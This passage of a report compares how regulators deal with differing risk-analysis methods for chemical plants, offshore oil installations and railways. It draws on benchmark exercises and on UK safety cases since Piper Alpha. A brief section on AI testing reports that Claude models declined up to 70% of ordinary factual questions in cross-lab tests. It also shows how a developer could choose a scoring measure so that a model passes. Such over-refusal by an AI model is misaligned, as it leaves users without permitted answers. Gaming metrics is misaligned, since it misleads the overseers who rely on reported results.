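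For the refrigerated tank, the teams' answers differed because they defined "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some teams assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, so gas escaped only through the damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof broke. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty in the whole exercise. A regulator can set a definition fairly easily, and a common structure would settle it.

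### Agreement about which accidents are likelier

Despite these differences, the six teams largely agreed on the order of the accidents. All six put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely, and four put the failure of a ship loading arm among the most likely. Teams can agree on the order even when their frequencies differ, because making all of a team's frequencies ten times too high doesn't change their order.

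A company can therefore put some trust in such a ranking when deciding what to fix first. But the ranking doesn't help a regulator compare two plants that different teams have analysed. If one plant's figures are ten times higher, the difference may come from the teams rather than the plants.

The seventh team used a deterministic method. Instead of calculating frequencies, it counted how many independent things had to go wrong before each accident could happen. It put the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, while the other six teams put it among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that its results could not be compared with the others, because the number of barriers doesn't measure their strength. A barrier that fails once in a million years counts the same as one that fails every month.

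### How much margin a pass needs

Regulators use the end result of a QRA more than the separate frequencies. To decide where houses can safely be built, planners draw a line around the plant at a chosen level of individual risk, which is the yearly chance that an accident would kill someone who was always at a given spot. Five teams produced lines that could be compared. For a risk of 10⁻⁵ a year, the line's average distance from the plant ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres between teams. For 10⁻⁶ it ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, so the team with the farthest line would have kept houses off about four times as much land as the team with the nearest.

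These differences are much smaller than a factor of 14,000. A single accident makes up only part of the total risk, so a large change in its frequency may move the line only a little. It is therefore wrong to quote the 14,000 as the error in a whole risk analysis.

The teams also calculated societal risk, which is the chance of killing many people at once. The Dutch criterion allowed accidents that kill *N* or more people to happen at most 10⁻³/*N*² times a year, so the limit at a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year was 10 deaths. The six teams' estimates for that frequency ran from 20 to 2,000 deaths, or from 20 to 200 without the highest estimate.

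The teams' estimates differed by a factor of 100, yet every team concluded that the plant was too dangerous, because the organisers had exaggerated the population and so put even the lowest estimate at twice the limit. If a fifth as many people had lived there and the deaths had fallen in proportion, the estimates would have run from 4 to 400, and the plant would have passed or failed depending on the team.

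A pass is therefore trustworthy only if the result is below the limit by more than the methods differ. If the limit is 10⁻⁶ a year and methods differ by a factor of 10, a company whose consultant calculates 5 × 10⁻⁷ passes, but another consultant might have calculated as much as 5 × 10⁻⁶, which fails. If the first consultant had calculated 8 × 10⁻⁸, the highest figure from anyone else would have been 8 × 10⁻⁷, which still passes. Failures are uncertain in the same way, since a result of 5 × 10⁻⁶ may be the highest that any consultant would give, with the lowest at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Only results below 10⁻⁷ or above 10⁻⁵ lead to the same verdict whichever consultant does the work.

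In ASSURANCE, the 10⁻⁵ line was on average 615 metres from the plant and the 10⁻⁶ line 1,179 metres. Under this rule, a planner who had set the limit at 10⁻⁵ and then asked for a tenfold margin would have had to keep nearly four times as much land free of houses.

The rule also requires an estimate of the spread, and an experiment with six or seven teams can easily underestimate it. Teams that rely on the same old failure data may all be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is only weak evidence that their answers are correct.

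### Companies that asked a second expert

In Flanders, the northern part of Belgium, the problem has affected permits. Companies there hire a government-recognised expert to calculate their risk, and until recently the experts were largely free to choose their methods. *New Manual for Risk Calculations in Flanders* (Imbrechts, 2019) reports that a few companies whose calculated risk was too high for a permit had another expert redo the calculation. The second figure was much lower, and low enough for a permit.

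The regulator should assume that the figure it receives is low. This can happen without anyone lying, just as a developer can, without lying, run five tests and report only one that its system passed.

The Flemish government gave four experts the same invented cases and asked them to work as they normally would. The table shows how far each expert's risk contour for 10⁻⁶ a year extended from the site, before and after the experts agreed on some common assumptions.

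| Case | At first | After agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse fire | 88 to 532 metres | 200 to 333 metres |
| Tank of pentane, a flammable liquid | 56 to 416 metres | 56 to 195 metres |
| Tank of butadiene, a flammable liquefied gas | 30 to 140 metres | 32 to 55 metres |

In the warehouse case, one expert found that the site broke the limit for societal risk, and another found no societal risk at all. Most of the difference came from whether they assumed the hot smoke would rise above people's heads. Three experts had assumed that it wouldn't, and one that it would. When all four calculated the case both ways, none of them found any societal risk if the smoke rose. The experiment identified the assumption that the permit depended on, but measurements of real fires are needed to determine which assumption is true.

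### Shared guidelines and a smaller spread

ASSURANCE followed an exercise that the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran from 1988 to 1990, which Amendola, Contini and Ziomas described in 1992. Its eleven teams also analysed an ammonia store, and CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a 15,000-tonne tank for that exercise too. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, recall that the teams' results differed greatly and that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail, which was the reason for the second exercise.

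In *Benchmark risk analysis models*, Ale, Golbach and colleagues (2002) had five participants analyse an imaginary plant with five different sets of tools. All followed the coloured books, the official Dutch guidelines on risk analysis, which explained how to calculate the spread of a gas, the number of deaths and the overall risk. The results were largely within a factor of ten of each other, which Ale and colleagues thought a tremendous improvement on earlier exercises.

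The guidelines may explain the closer agreement, since participants differed little on accidents the guidelines covered and more where they offered less help. But the three exercises involved different plants, teams and years, and didn't all measure the same thing, so they are not a controlled comparison. The five tools were also all Dutch, and analysts from the same country may have thought alike even without the guidelines.

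Every participant departed from the guidelines somewhere, either because the software couldn't follow them or because the participant found them impractical or disagreed with them on principle. Ale and colleagues did not expect the authorities to notice such departures in real cases, or to insist consistently that the guidelines be followed. Guidelines may still bring results closer together when nobody checks compliance, but an outsider can't assume that two companies citing the same guideline used the same method.

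In a new industry, it may be hard even to measure how much the answers differ. *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, describes how nine organisations analysed an imaginary filling station for hydrogen cars. Two of them sorted accidents into a coloured grid by likelihood and severity. One put more than 20 accidents in the red zone, and the other put all of its accidents in the green zone, where no further precautions are needed. But their grids used different scales, so red and green didn't mean the same thing in both.

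The organisations also disagreed about basic physics. Their estimates of the chance that escaping hydrogen would not catch fire ranged from 0 to 85%. Their methods and outputs differed so much that the organisers had to add a second round with fixed accident scenarios before they could compare much.

### The Netherlands makes one method compulsory

Ale and colleagues had said that further improvement would be difficult unless the coloured books became law. The Dutch government went further and prescribed the software as well. It had a strong reason. Dutch law bans new homes and schools wherever the individual risk is above 10⁻⁶ a year, so a small change in a calculation can decide whether someone may build on expensive land. In 2006 the government chose SAFETI-NL, a restricted version of commercial DNV software, and in 2008 it made the program and a detailed manual compulsory.

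Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*, reviewed the method's use after five years. They work for RIVM, the public institute that manages the method, so they were partly evaluating their own work, but they report problems as well as gains. The main gain was that officials could check a company's report by running the same program on the input files submitted with it. Officials who did so found that the data in a report sometimes differed from the data in the files, often because of a copying error. They also had fewer arguments with companies about methods.

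The drawbacks were mostly of the kinds that opponents of prescription would predict:

- The program looked easier than it was. An organisation could get a licence by sending one employee on a four-day course, and about 190 organisations had one by 2010. They shared only about 250 analyses a year, so most had little practice, and the quality of their work varied widely.
- The failure frequencies were fixed, so a company that installed better safety equipment had trouble getting credit for it.
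- New science was slow to arrive, because each update required a change in the law and could move the boundaries around existing plants.
- A company could propose a better model for a special case, but only two had tried in five years.

van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2013), in *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*, were harsher. They wrote on behalf of the Hazardous Substances Council, which advised the Dutch government, and examined one accident closely: a truck carrying liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) bursts while it unloads at a filling station. They called the method's robustness "artificially high". Everyone got the same answer because everyone had to enter the same numbers, and the answer was still very sensitive to those numbers. With the prescribed frequency, the 10⁻⁶ line lay 50 metres from the point where the truck unloads. A frequency only 50% higher would move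 it to 100 metres, and one ten times higher would move it to 190 metres.

The frequency had a weak basis. Van Xanten and colleagues traced it to three studies from 1969 to 1975, mainly of steam vessels. Around the end of the 1970s, Dutch analysts divided the result by at least ten without giving a thorough reason. Britain used more recent data, and its frequency for such explosions at fixed tanks was 40 to 140 times higher. The manual also contained a physically wrong formula for the chance of ignition. The stated reason for using it was that it kept results in line with earlier analyses.

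Two Dutch sites could now be compared in the sense that any difference between their figures came from what the analysts had entered about the sites. But the method gave the same chance of an explosion for a large chemical plant as for a filling station, regardless of staff skill or the condition of the equipment. Two identical tanks got the same figure even if one owner maintained it well and the other let it rust, which is a serious drawback if the regulator wants to know which company is safer.

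In *Quantifying Safety with a QRA*, Boot (2013) argues that prescribing the software removed the differences without explaining them. Boot had an interest in the question because he worked for TNO, which sells a competing program, but his evidence is still useful. Even when he gave several programs the same accident frequencies and lethal areas, their figures for individual risk differed by around 50%, especially close to the plant. Some programs had simplified the shape of the gas cloud into a few blocks.

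He wanted the government to prescribe default values, let analysts depart from them with reasons, and require every report to state:

- the models it used for the release and spread of the substance
- the formulas that turn a dose of gas or heat into a chance of death
- the values of the settings that matter most
- the way the program adds up the risk, including the size of its grid.

This is close to a common structure within which each developer chooses its own methods. Two analyses could still disagree, but a reader could find out why.

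According to RIVM, the compulsory version of the software eventually became so outdated that it did not support Windows 8 or 10, and switching to a newer one would change the calculated risks. The Dutch consultancy AVIV has since studied the effects of a planned version, 9.2. RIVM and DNV have agreed to add no new models to it, and to keep changes in the area inside the risk lines below 10% in the test cases, with some exceptions. Stability matters when people have built houses according to the old lines, but the agreement limits how much the program can improve.

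### Different methods can also agree

Two studies from 2011, by contrast, found that different methods gave similar results. *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches* (Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble, 2011) applied the official methods of Britain, France, the Netherlands and the Walloon region of Belgium to an imaginary LPG plant. The methods were very different but gave similar safety distances. INERIS and RIVM's *Benchmark study for a flammable liquid depot* found considerable similarity between the French and Dutch results for an imaginary fuel depot.

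Differences in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The Dutch frequency for a bursting LPG tank was far lower than the British one, but the Dutch formula for deaths from heat gave higher estimates. For the explosion of one large truck, van Xanten and colleagues found that the chance of death was above half within 200 metres under the Dutch formula and within 130 metres under the British one. Each country may also have adjusted its method over the years until the distances seemed reasonable. Either way, agreement on one plant does not guarantee agreement on the next, where the differences may add up instead.

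### Why Flanders did not follow

Flanders, which could learn from the Dutch experience, published a manual of common assumptions in 2017 but let experts keep their own software. When the results still varied too much, the government commissioned a study of twelve options, which Imbrechts and Gommers (2025) summarise in *Road to more uniform and more transparent results for the QRA*.

The study advised against making one program compulsory because experts would still interpret the same plant differently and each update would change the results. Complete uniformity would require a program that was never updated, but the government wanted to use new science. Having a single organisation do every analysis would have produced the most uniform results, but it would have left the government dependent on one supplier and companies without a choice of expert.

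The study recommended instead that experts work through difficult cases together, and that the government recalculate companies' results with its own reference program. The government intends to do both. If the two results differ, that is a reason to question the expert about the assumptions behind the difference. Companies can still choose their own methods, and the regulator gets a rough measure of how much results vary by method for the plant under review. The regulator needs extra staff to do this.

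Companies and experts also asked for the limits to be applied less rigidly, so that a result slightly above or below a limit would no longer decide the outcome by itself. The argument for a margin supports the same request.

### Several testers and one AI model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, held its first joint test in 2024. American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on keeping to the facts in a given text, and on its command of several languages. In a later exercise covering ten languages, human graders sometimes disagreed with the AI model that graded the same answers, so the choice of grader can change a result even when the questions and answers stay the same.

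In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. In one test, OpenAI gave the models factual questions without web access to measure how often they made things up. Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made more mistakes, so which models did better depends on how one scores a refusal.

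The choice of method can change which model has the lower error rate. In an invented example with 100 questions, model X answers 30 and gets 12 wrong, while model Y answers 90 and gets 27 wrong. X has the lower error rate as a share of all questions (12% against 27%), but Y has the lower rate as a share of the questions each model answered (30% against 40%).

| Way of scoring | Model X | Model Y |
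|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 12% | 27% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions answered | 40% | 30% |

Model X is better by one measure and worse by the other, although nobody disputes any of the answers. If a regulator set a 20% limit without specifying the measure, X's developer could pass by choosing the first. As with "catastrophic rupture", the disagreement is about a definition, and the regulator can settle it with one sentence specifying the measure.

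Anyone who has an AI model's answers can score them again in minutes, whereas chemical engineers can't wait 6.7 million years to see whether a loading arm fails. A regulator could require developers to submit the answers along with the score, then check whether the model passes under every reasonable scoring method.

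## Offshore oil: what three decades of safety cases show

A regulator that accepts different methods has to decide what to do when they disagree. Britain's offshore regulator has faced this problem since 1993. It judges a safety case for every oil and gas installation in British waters, but lets each company choose how to analyse its risks. Britain introduced the system in response to the deadliest accident in the industry's history.

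### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded and burned, killing 165 workers and two rescuers (Pape, 1992, *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*). One shift had left maintenance on a pump unfinished, and the permit system failed to warn the next shift. When workers started the pump, gas escaped and exploded. The first explosion knocked out the fire controls, and two neighbouring platforms fed the fire by continuing to pump oil and gas into shared pipelines (Paterson, 2011, *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*).

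Detailed safety rules were in force at the time. Parliament had provided for them in 1971, after the drilling rig Sea Gem sank in 1965 and killed 13 people. Officials did not finish them until 1980. The rules on controlling wells came last, when some of the largest platforms were already producing. The Department of Energy enforced the rules and also issued the licences to drill, which gave it a possible conflict of interest.

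Lord Cullen, a senior Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations in 1990. The government accepted them all. He wanted the operator of each installation to submit a safety case showing that its management system was adequate, that it had found and controlled the major hazards, and that the crew would have a temporary refuge and a way off in an emergency. He also wanted HSE to take over from the Department of Energy as the offshore safety regulator.

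Cullen wanted to keep some fixed rules. The minister who presented the report told Parliament that new regulations would mainly set goals, but that some detailed prescriptive ones would still be necessary (Hansard, 1990). One such rule, in force since 1989, already required companies to fit emergency shutdown valves to their pipelines.

### How a company gets its case accepted

The first Safety Case Regulations took effect in May 1993. Companies had six months to submit cases for existing installations, and HSE had until 30 November 1995 to assess them. Since then it has been illegal to operate an installation without an accepted case. The process works like this:

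1. The company submits a case that describes the installation and its surroundings. It must show that the management system is adequate, that the company audits it, and that the company has identified every major accident hazard and controlled the risks.
2. Specialists in subjects such as wells, structures and electrical systems assess the case. HSE's *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance* gives them a common template or guide for each subject. A case manager oversees the work, and HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2022) requires the company's agreement before the decision date can move.
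3. The assessors raise their concerns, and the company answers them or changes its plans.
4. HSE accepts or rejects the case.
5. The company must then follow the procedures in its case, and can face prosecution if it doesn't. HSE uses the case to plan its inspections.
6. The company keeps the case up to date, and needs HSE's acceptance again before it makes a material change.

Parliament has replaced the regulations twice:

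| Regulations | Main features |
|---|---|
| 1992 | A safety case for every installation, a new submission every three years, and quantitative risk analysis (QRA) |
| 2005 | A thorough review every five years instead of a new submission, no specific duty to use QRA, and a simple notification instead of a safety case at the design stage |
| 2015 | Major environmental incidents added to the accidents that a case must cover, and a new duty to have a company-wide policy on preventing major accidents |

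According to Paterson, HSE relaxed the rules in 2005 for two reasons. Companies increasingly saw the first regulations as bureaucratic, and each round of new submissions seemed to bring less improvement than the last. HSE also thought that QRA had left risk assessment to consultants, and wanted the companies' own managers to take charge of it.

HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, published in 2006, lists 36 principles that assessors apply. Companies can choose their methods but have to justify them. The document describes several ways to identify hazards, says that none suits every case, and requires the company to explain its choice. A company must also explain why it quantified some risks and used judgement for others.

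Some of the principles stop companies from choosing methods that make a risk look smaller than it is. A company may not divide a risk into so many pieces that each looks trivial. For a platform that is normally unattended, it should calculate the risk per year spent aboard instead of per calendar year. Suppose a technician spends 5% of the year on such a platform and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying there each calendar year. That is a tenth of the industry's usual limit of 1 in 1,000, but the risk per year aboard is 1 in 500, twice the limit.

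A company that uses QRA to argue against a precaution faces particular scrutiny. If engineering judgement or good practice favours the precaution, the company has to explain in detail why its calculation should prevail. This is a sensible response to the disagreements in the benchmark exercises, because it stops a company from avoiding an expensive precaution just by finding a consultant with a lower risk estimate.

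### The parts that every case shares

Every company has to produce a list of safety-critical elements, whatever method it uses. These are the parts of an installation whose failure could cause or greatly worsen a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. They include shutdown valves, gas detectors, fire pumps and the walls of the refuge. The company sets a performance standard for each, and an independent and competent person checks throughout the installation's life that the equipment meets it. Independent verification replaced a system of certificates in the second half of the 1990s.

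In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor (2018) list five properties that a performance standard should cover. The table applies them to a shutdown valve, using invented figures.

| Property | Requirement | How a verifier could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The valve closes within 30 seconds of a signal | Time a test closure |
| Reliability | It fails in no more than 1 test in 100 | Read the test records |
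| Availability | It is out of service for no more than one day a year | Read the maintenance log |
| Survivability | It still closes after 15 minutes in a fire | Check the fire test on that model |
| Dependence on other systems | It closes by itself if the power fails | Cut the power during a test |

A verifier can check that a valve closes within 30 seconds without knowing whether the company set that limit by QRA or by engineering judgement. Two companies with very different safety cases can therefore give an outsider the same kind of claim to check. But a valve that always closes in 30 seconds may still be too slow. That depends on how much gas would escape in that time and what the gas would do, and companies using different methods may reach different conclusions about both.

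The arrangement also depends on companies writing performance standards specific enough that equipment can fail them. In 1995 HSE identified the lack of meaningful standards, especially for fire and gas detection, as an industry-wide problem. Twelve years later, the audit that Steinzor cites found that many standards were still generic. Charles Woolfson, a critic of the industry, accused companies of resisting any regulation with specific targets by calling it old-fashioned and prescriptive.

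### The first two years

HSE was still assessing the first cases when it evaluated the new system. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) draws on five studies. Researchers from the University of Aberdeen interviewed 78 managers at 25 companies, collected cost figures from 19, and surveyed 1,102 workers on their way offshore. HSE staff studied the assessment records and the risk figures in the safety cases.

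By the end of March 1995, HSE had accepted 89 of the 216 safety cases it had received on time for existing installations. Assessors had issued formal notes on serious concerns, including 13 on problems that the company had to resolve before acceptance and 575 on problems that might prevent acceptance. In a small sample of notes, about 10% led to real changes in equipment or management, and the rest led only to clearer explanations or further information.

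Individual changes cost from about £10,000 to £8 million. One floating platform had six mooring lines replaced. Another platform's owner brought safety work forward by up to a year, including fire protection for the structure. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that the risks were tolerable and would not commit to improving the rig, so the owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. HSE thought the prospect of assessment might have done as much good as the assessment itself, because companies fixed problems before submitting their cases, but it could not measure this.

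The 19 companies spent or planned to spend £971 million on complying between 1992 and 1995. About 80% of this was for work on the installations, such as building refuges and moving living quarters, and 14% was for preparing the cases. The researchers estimated a cost of £1.19 billion to £1.36 billion for the whole industry at 1995 prices, near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast. The companies could quantify less than £20 million of financial benefits, but all said there were others they could not quantify.

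In the workers' survey, 72% said that compulsory safety cases made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But nearly a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, and over a fifth thought HSE wrote it.

Managers generally supported the system, but they complained about paperwork, too much reliance on QRA, and a gradual return to prescription. One manager had to produce separate cases for installations of identical design. None complained that assessors made inconsistent decisions. This is only weak evidence that HSE treated companies alike, because companies could not normally read each other's cases and so had little chance to notice unequal treatment.

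### What the risk figures could show

HSE also tried to use the safety cases to measure how much risk had fallen. It had finished assessing 92 cases by March 1995, but found enough suitable figures in only 13. The companies had presented their risks in different formats, with different scope and content, so HSE, the only organisation that could read every case, could not combine most of them into a single measure of risk.

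On those 13 installations, the companies' own calculations implied four deaths a year before the planned improvements and 1.19 afterwards, a fall of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. These figures were predictions, and the companies planned some of the improvements for commercial reasons.

The total of four deaths also depends on a definition. HSE defined each installation's figure as the yearly risk to someone who is there all the time, but calculated the total by applying that risk to twice the number of people on board, to include the crew on leave. On the stated definition, the total would be about two deaths a year. The fall is about 70% either way, because the same mistake in the earlier and later totals cancels out. HSE made a similar point about the uncertainties in the calculations, so it trusted before-and-after comparisons of a single installation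 more than the figures themselves.

### Did the regulations reduce leaks?

Major accidents are too rare for a count of them to be useful, so Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, studied leaks of oil and gas, which can lead to fires and explosions. Companies had 4,294 leaks in British waters between 1992 and 2012, 192 of them major. Acheampong and colleagues grouped installations by type, age, water depth and part of the North Sea, and compared each group's number of leaks with its number of installations from 1995 to 2011.

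They first used a Poisson model, which treats leaks as random events with an average rate that can change from year to year. The real counts varied more than this model allows, so they also used a negative binomial model, which permits extra variation. Both models showed a downward trend in leaks, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for the oil price.

| What the model included besides the type of installation | Yearly change, Poisson | Yearly change, negative binomial |
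|---|---|---|
| Time only | −3.2% (significant) | −3.6% (significant) |
| Time and oil price | −0.8% (not significant) | −5.1% (not significant) |
| Time, oil price and production | +2.1% (not significant) | −2.9% (not significant) |

A fall of 3.2% a year compounds to about 41% over the sixteen years from 1995 to 2011, and 3.6% a year to about 44%. The paper also mentions a 21% reduction over the period, but that figure is based on a fall of 0.21 leaks a year in the average group.

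Even a clear trend would not show that the regulations caused it. The data start two years after the regulations took effect, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison. Acheampong and colleagues used the passage of time to represent the effect of the regulations, but better equipment, more experienced crews or anything else that improved gradually would produce the same trend. They had no data on what companies spent on maintenance or how HSE chose which installations to inspect.

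The timing also fits poorly with the view that safety cases alone reduced leaks. When Acheampong and colleagues estimated each year separately, the leak rate stayed within about 8% of its 1995 level until 2004, then fell to about 60% of that level by 2008 and stayed there through 2010. (The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, probably because of a problem with the data.) Companies wrote their first cases and rebuilt their platforms in the early and mid-1990s, so any immediate benefit would have come mostly before the data begin. The later fall came after HSE's 2000 to 2004 inspection campaign on leaks, and during and after a second campaign on the condition of equipment.

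Major leaks, the most dangerous kind, fell much more steeply, from an average of 19 a year in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12. This drop is encouraging, but the averages don't account for changes in the number or type of installations.

Other changes after 1988 make the causes harder to separate. The companies in the Aberdeen survey spent £465 million on emergency shutdown valves between 1988 and 1992 because of the fixed rule from 1989. The shock of the disaster also affected managers. Nine of the 21 companies that held safety cases said the regulations had influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence. Cullen's report proposed the regulations, so even the managers could not fully separate the influence of one from the other.

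### What inspectors found on the platforms

HSE's second campaign, Key Programme 3 (KP3), was the 2004–2007 audit of 100 installations that Steinzor used as evidence against safety cases. Drilling Contractor's *3 year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* traces the programme to the 1990s, when low oil prices led companies to cut staff and maintenance. Equipment deteriorated, and two workers died in 2002 as a direct result.

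Every installation in use had an accepted safety case, as the law required, yet the plant was in poor condition at most of those inspected. Safety and Health Practitioner's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) describes past maintenance backlogs of 26,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person. According to Paterson, companies struggled to track which equipment was defective or overdue for maintenance. They also poorly understood how the decay of ordinary equipment could affect safety-critical elements in a major accident. However, they controlled the main structures, and the pipes and vessels that hold oil and gas, reasonably well.

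Steve Walker of HSE told Offshore Technology that some installations were good, but that he was worried about the variation "not only between, but within, companies". A company's installations are likely to share a management system, and their safety cases are likely to describe it similarly, so a reader could not have told from those descriptions which installation had the rusty valves.

Critics can fairly say that neither acceptance nor independent verification had kept the equipment in good order. Supporters can answer that the regulator found the problem and acted on it. *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure* (Izundu, 2007) reports that HSE threatened companies with closure or prosecution. A follow-up in 2009 found good progress. Paterson concludes that the fault lay in how companies and HSE had applied the system, and that a regulator has to keep looking for risks that companies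 overlook because of cost. KP3 supports this, but it also means that an accepted safety case is weak evidence of an installation's present condition unless someone keeps inspecting the installation.

### Eight hundred pages

Safety cases have also grown too long to be useful to many of the people they are meant to protect. Thompson and Taylor, consultants at ERM, describe documents of 800 to 1,000 pages that sit on a shelf once HSE has accepted them. They write from experience and give no data on how many people read safety cases, but they are criticising work that consultants like them are paid to do.

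They blame the way HSE assesses cases. Each specialist wants detail on one subject, and the case has to be self-contained, so companies put in everything that any specialist might ask for. A description of the management system alone can run to well over 100 pages. Some of the required information, such as the number of lavatories and room temperatures, has nothing to do with major accidents. The number of regulations has also grown, from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015.

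Common assessment templates help HSE ask every company the same questions, but companies may write to satisfy the template. Thompson and Taylor say this has turned the exercise into box-ticking, and they oppose a standard format for the whole safety case for the same reason.

Their own proposal still gives every case the same core. This core would explain how the company identified its major hazards and safety-critical elements, what each element must do, and how the company chose, maintains and verifies that standard. Everything else would go into linked databases. A crew would find such a document much easier to use, and the claims that an outsider can check would be at the front. An assessor would still need access to the databases to judge whether the standards were right.

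### Why the United States kept its own system

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the European Union required safety cases in a 2013 directive. The United States split up an agency that had both promoted drilling and regulated it, a change like the one Cullen had recommended, but did not make companies submit a safety case for acceptance.

Accepting or rejecting every safety case takes many expert staff, and the American regulator had far too few inspectors to meet Hopkins's conditions. Other objections were matters of principle, such as Steinzor's objection to the secrecy of British safety cases.

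The British record was not strong enough to settle the argument. The KP3 results were less than three years old when Deepwater Horizon exploded. Paterson pointed out in 2011 that no major disaster had yet tested the British system, and advised Americans to borrow from it selectively. A committee of the British Parliament thought the system was better than the American one, but worried that companies were still reacting to disasters instead of preparing for the worst case. These objections don't prove why Washington decided as it did, but they show that the United States would have needed much more than a new document.

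### What British assessors compare

HSE tells its assessors to judge each case against the published principles. The assessors ask whether the company has found its hazards systematically, justified its methods, allowed for uncertainty and adopted every reasonably practicable precaution. They don't have to decide whether one platform is safer than another.

Other companies' practices affect the assessment only indirectly, through standards of good practice. A company can defend an activity by showing that it follows these standards or is no riskier than if it did. Assessors who have read many cases also notice shared weaknesses. In 1995 HSE used this experience to list problems common to whole types of installation, such as inadequate models of ship collisions, and raised them with industry bodies.

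HSE took a different approach to compare installations. It sent teams of three inspectors with standard question sheets, according to its *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*. The inspectors scored each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated one, green for compliance, or white if they had not tested it. The results were comparable because the inspectors had asked the same questions everywhere and looked at the equipment themselves.

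## Rail: fixed rules for accepting risk, free choice of analysis

Britain extended safety cases from oil platforms to railways in 1994 and dropped them for railways in 2006. Since then, rail companies across Europe have followed a method that fixes how they may show that a risk is acceptable but lets them choose how to analyse it.

### The British rail safety case and its end

British Rail, a state company, used to run both the trains and the tracks. When the government privatised the railways in the 1990s, Railtrack took over the tracks and many other companies ran the trains. Each company had to write a safety case covering its safety policy, risk assessment, management system and controls, according to a page on Chris Johnson's University of Glasgow website. It also had to show how it would work with the others, since a train operator relies on signals that another company maintains. HSE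 accepted Railtrack's safety case, and Railtrack accepted those of its customers, the train operators. In an answer in Hansard (1996), a minister named Great Western among the operators whose safety cases Railtrack had already accepted.

On 5 October 1999 a Great Western express and a Thames Trains commuter train collided head-on at Ladbroke Grove in west London. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 350, according to ORR, Britain's rail regulator. The Thames train had passed a red signal. Other drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in about six years, and an accepted safety case had not led anyone to fix it.

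Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led this one. Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded* reports that the government immediately accepted all 74 recommendations in his second report, published in September 2001. Cullen wanted to keep safety cases, both as a tool for a company's own managers and as something an outside body could hold the company to. By then, new regulations had made HSE responsible for accepting the train operators' cases.

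A European directive of 2004 ended railway safety cases. It required every mainline operator to have a safety management system and a certificate showing that the regulator had accepted it. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) explains that common rules were meant to make it easier to run trains across borders. The government also wanted less bureaucracy, with inspectors spending less time reading safety cases and more time checking what companies did in practice. It expected this to prevent some accidents but could not estimate how many.

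| | Safety case, under the 2000 regulations | Safety certificate, under the 2006 regulations |
|---|---|---|
| The company's duty | Describe a safety management system and follow it | Set up a safety management system that deals with the risks of its operations |
| How long acceptance lasts | No fixed end, with a review after three years | Up to five years |
| Can the regulator withdraw it? | No provision for this | Yes |
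| Important changes | HSE must agree first | The company tells the regulator but doesn't need its agreement |

Network Rail, which had replaced Railtrack, objected to losing a rule that made train operators comply with Network Rail's safety case. The government replied that the directive treated all the companies as equals in a shared system. Heritage railways objected to the end of inspectors' formal approval of new equipment, because small railways might not have the expertise to check it themselves. According to RPC's *Railways and other guided transport systems* (2016), an opinion from the committee that reviews the British government's cost estimates, officials had expected the 2006 regulations to cost businesses £5 million to £9.4 million a year, with savings later as companies adapted the rules to their own size.

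A safety certificate shows only that the regulator has accepted the way a company manages safety. In European law, the argument that a particular train or signal is safe enough comes from a separate risk assessment, which a company has to make when it changes something important.

### The common safety method, step by step

The rules for this assessment are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which replaced a version from 2009. Britain has kept its own copy of the regulation since leaving the EU. It covers changes to equipment, to operating procedures and to the way a company is organised. A company goes through these steps:

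1. **Define the system.** The company describes what the system is for, where it begins and ends, what it connects to, the conditions it will work in and the assumptions behind the assessment.
2. **Decide whether the change is significant.** If the change affects safety, the company considers how bad a failure could be, how new and how complex the change is, and how hard it would be to monitor or reverse. It also has to count recent changes that it judged too small to matter. If it decides that the change isn't significant, it only has to keep documents that justify the decision.
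3. **Identify the hazards.** A competent team lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard in a hazard record. It can set aside the very small ones if it gives a reason.
4. **Accept each risk by at least one of three routes.** These are a code of practice, a comparison with a similar system, and an explicit estimate of the risk. Each produces safety requirements for the system.
5. **Show that the system meets those requirements.**
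6. **Get an independent report.** An assessor checks both the process and its results, and reports any failure to comply. The company then declares in writing that it has controlled all the risks it identified.

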